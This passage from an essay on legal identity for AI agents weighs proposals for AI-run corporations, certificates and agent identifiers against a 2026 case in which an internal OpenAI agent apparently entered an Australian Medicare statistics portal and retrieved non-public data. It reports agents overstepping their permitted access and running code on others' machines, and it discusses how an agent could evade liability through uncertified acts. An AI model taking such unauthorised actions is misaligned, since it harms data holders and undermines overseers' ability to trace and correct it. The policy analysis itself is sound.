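and a manager that cares only about the A-corp's resources will take the shortcut. With £500,000 in the account, the expected loss would be £25,000, and the manager would refrain. Arbel and colleagues are open to exposing owners to more liability if experience shows that it's necessary, and courts could treat so small a balance as underfunding. Either remedy relies on the human owner again, which is what thick identity was meant to make less necessary.

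### Balkin, LoPucki and Chan

In 2015, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that when a robot or AI system does harm or good, the law mainly has to decide which people bear the duties and which hold the rights. On this view, the law needs only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues reply that making owners pay doesn't deter harm they had no practical way to prevent.

Owners have more control than that reply implies. The furniture maker may be unable to foresee a particular decision, but it can choose whether to use an agent, how much money to give it and which tasks to keep for people. An owner who must pay for all the harm has a reason to make these choices carefully. The A-corp's money also came from the owner, so a fine on the A-corp is partly a fine on a human. Balkin's position is weaker when the owner is abroad or has no money, but in those cases the A-corp helps mainly if the law makes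 it hold enough money in advance, and that requirement has more to do with insurance than with legal identity.

Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he thought such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. He also feared that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would have publicly recorded owners, and that large countries could deny unregistered agents access to their markets and to computing power. Denying access would hinder an anonymous agent that needs to rent computers from a legitimate company, but it would do less against one that uses somebody else's computers without permission, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

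An owner might also spread risky work over many small A-corps and let the ones that cause harm go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, but a cost high enough to do so would also hinder widespread adoption.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) makes the more modest suggestion of giving individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, identifiers that anyone dealing with them could use to look up information about them. This doesn't require a new legal person. Arbel and colleagues accept that such identifiers could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

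Much of the technology for identifiers is in place. OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets a program act on a user's behalf, provides tokens with a limited scope and lifetime, and a 2013 addition covers revoking them. Browsers routinely check the certificates of websites they connect to. In July 2025, the US standards institute NIST issued new guidelines on authentication. These general standards establish only that a program holds a valid credential. When Arbel and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, a public registry applying these standards to AI agents was still a proposal.

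Identifiers would probably give overseers and injured outsiders most of the benefit sooner, since they don't depend on a theory of how AIs respond to fines. An A-corp adds a fund to compensate the injured.

### Acts without a certificate

The certificate works best for orders, payments and contracts, where the other party can refuse to proceed without it. Much of the harm in the 2026 incidents happened outside such transactions.

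The package that Mythos 5 published, for example, ran on other people's machines without anyone asking it for credentials. If an act without a certificate is never the A-corp's, an agent could help its A-corp avoid liability by doing the risky part of its work through uncertified code. The control test had the same fault, since it let an agent escape accountability by giving up control. The court in *Morris* avoided this problem by attributing the worm's entries to the man who released it. Arbel and colleagues would still hold people liable for negligently creating a harmful system, and would penalise unregistered agents. But someone would first have to find out whose agent it was, which is the problem the certificate was supposed to solve.

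It would be better to treat the certificate as sufficient but not necessary evidence that an act is the A-corp's. A supplier could then refuse an unsigned order, and the victim of an unsigned program could still prove by other means where it came from.

If the agent instead talks the purchasing clerk into paying a supplier in advance, she pays with her own password. The supplier's bank sees an ordinary payment by a human, and the proposal is designed to place no new burden on humans who act for themselves. A signature on the agent's email would at least prove which A-corp wrote to her. Whether the payment counts as hers would still depend on whether the email deceived her, as in the law of innocent agency.

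Like the signatures on the agents' message board, the certificate proves only that the sender held the key, so if the key is stolen, the certificate identifies the wrong party. Under the proposal, an A-corp is bound by whatever an AI does with the A-corp's credentials, even if the AI misused a powerful token that the manager gave it. This gives managers a strong reason to guard their keys. But if a court applied the same rule to theft, the furniture maker would have to pay for a thief's orders, and the certificate would hide who the thief was. The trail of tokens would help show where the leak was, and the manager could revoke the stolen token, but only after somebody had noticed the theft.

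### The Medicare portal

In 2026, Australia had to deal with an incident involving a thinly identified AI agent, without certificates or a registry. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), it then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

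OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of old runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

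OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. By the time he testified, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

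A certificate would have done little to shorten most of this delay. The portal served the public, so its operator had no reason to ask visitors for an A-corp's credentials, and an agent that gets in without permission can also withhold its certificate. If OpenAI's agents had signed all their web traffic, Services Australia could have traced the visit, but only after noticing that something was wrong. Faster detection by OpenAI would have helped more. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

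Thick identity would have helped even less, because the run was presumably over long before anyone looked for it, and fining it would have achieved nothing. The Australian proposals concern the company instead.

The inquiry's committee sent its early advice to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. Xinhua reports in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) that the committee concluded the breach showed that Australian data needed stronger safeguards. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

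The government had ordered a separate rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to consider a new criminal offence of failure to prevent. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, it would apply when a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is close to Balkin's approach. Prosecutors would have to show what the company neglected rather than what the model intended, which would avoid the difficulty of applying *Morris* to Mythos 5. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty.

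It is uncertain whether anyone broke existing law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent didn't, while Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI*, a Vietnamese report from the same week, calls the matter unclear. Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then OpenAI had named itself and apologised, which completed thin identification, but no court was going to decide whose act it was.

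The committee's final report came out in late November with 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) lists independent audits, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems. None of the measures in its summary would give agents their own legal identity.

One recommendation addresses the motive to keep an agent's acts hard to trace. Regulators could not impose penalties based on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. A company would then have less to fear from reporting, and the authorities would depend less on its honesty if evaluators were already inside the company. Without such evaluators, an independent investigation of the Medicare breach could hardly have begun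 before 10 September, because apparently only OpenAI knew until then that there was something to investigate.
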